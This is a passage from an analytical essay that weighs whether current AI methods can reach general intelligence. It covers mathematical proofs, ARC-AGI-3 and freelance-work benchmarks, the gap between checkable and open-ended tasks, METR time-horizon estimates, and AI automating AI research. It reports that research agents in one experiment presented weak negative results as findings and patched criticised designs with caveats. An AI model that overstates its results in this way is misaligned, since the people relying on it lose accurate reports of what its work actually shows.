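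Nobody chose these projects to be strange, so the result is weaker evidence about premise 2 than the games are, but it is better evidence about breadth. If every new kind of work required a separate effort, a sixteenfold rise in about a year would be hard to explain, unless developers were training on very many kinds at once. The result also completes the answer to Chollet, since a client's description of a project is close to his product description. But the best model still fell short on almost three projects in five.

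According to Anthropic's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the same index, although it had nearly perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted set-up. A model can therefore work out an unfamiliar game faster than most people and still fail at about four out of five paid jobs. Finding the rules of a new situation is part of general intelligence, but a freelancer must also guess what the client would like, notice that a drawing looks wrong and keep a long project consistent.

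GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture is that if no single line holds two parts of a network together, some collection of closed loops uses every line exactly twice. The proof could not have been in the model's training examples, because nobody had found one. By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

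If premise 2 means that models can only repeat known answers, it is false. A weaker reading could still be true, because although the question was new, models have read a great deal of mathematics and practised on many problems with checkable answers. Their results can also be uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the conjecture but scored so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games that the result confused its makers.

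### Tasks that no program can check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. If they are right, premise 2 needs rewording, because current methods would do well wherever a model can practise against a reliable check, even on unfamiliar problems, and less well elsewhere.

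Their main evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers weren't on the web, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with $3,000 to spend on the model. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were much like those of the human authors. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When an AI reviewer criticised the design, they added caveats instead of changing it. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished early with more than half of the money unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it.

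Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same faults. Stronger models have come out since, so the result describes models available in mid-2026.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found a similar contrast in November. It published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

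Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly. He thinks harder-to-check work is only a couple of years behind. In one set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. In a test of philosophical and other conceptual arguments, models would match experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. He accepts that research judgment and creative writing may be improving more slowly than most skills.

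Both sides can be right, because a model can improve on both checkable and open-ended tasks while the gap between them grows. Suppose its score rises from 50% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 20% on open-ended ones. The gap has grown from 45 points to 75. However, scores on different tests don't share a scale, so the size of the gap means little. The length of time by which progress on open-ended tasks lags behind progress on checkable ones is easier to interpret.

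*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives figures for estimating the delay. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete, in hours of human work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 times those that models manage in OpenAI's own research and 41 times those at Google. METR's original chart showed the length doubling every four months. At that rate, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months, and a factor of 41 is about 21 months.

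This is surprisingly close to Todd's estimate of a couple of years. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, because the length of real tasks grew more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing and Todd's estimate will be too short. The comparison is rough, since the tasks researchers give a model differ from those in a benchmark.

To score any test of open-ended work, somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like, and developers can then train models on similar judgments. The tasks that are hardest to check may therefore be missing from the evidence on both sides.

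### Could AI find the missing method?

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion might not matter for long. Current methods could produce a system that isn't generally intelligent but is good enough at AI research to discover a method that works. Sutskever thinks such a method exists, because people learn so well from so little data.

Patel finds this very implausible. Researchers have worked on the problem for most of a century, he says, and the automated researcher would have to solve it without the basic learning abilities of a child. He adds that a developer who really expected to automate research wouldn't bother teaching models to make a consultant's slides.

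The second point is weak, because slides bring in money that can pay for research. The first assumes that an inventor needs the ability that the invention will have, which isn't generally true, since people who can't fly build aeroplanes. But a researcher does need some way to tell whether an idea has worked.

Todd argues that the search for a more efficient learning algorithm is probably a checkable task, and the checking may be fairly easy. A program can train two methods on the same growing portions of data and measure which reaches a given error with fewer examples, as Hestness and colleagues did when they measured learning curves. They found that changes in network design lowered the curves without making them steeper, so an AI searching for a method that learns as efficiently as a person should look for one that makes the curves steeper. The test becomes expensive if an advantage appears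 only in very large models, and it works only for abilities that the test data measure.

Choosing what to try is harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, for example when training a small language model. But their own agents failed at deciding which evidence would settle a question and when to give up an approach. METR reported in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, where researchers still direct the work. Such a speedup could produce a better method sooner, even if people have to supply the idea.
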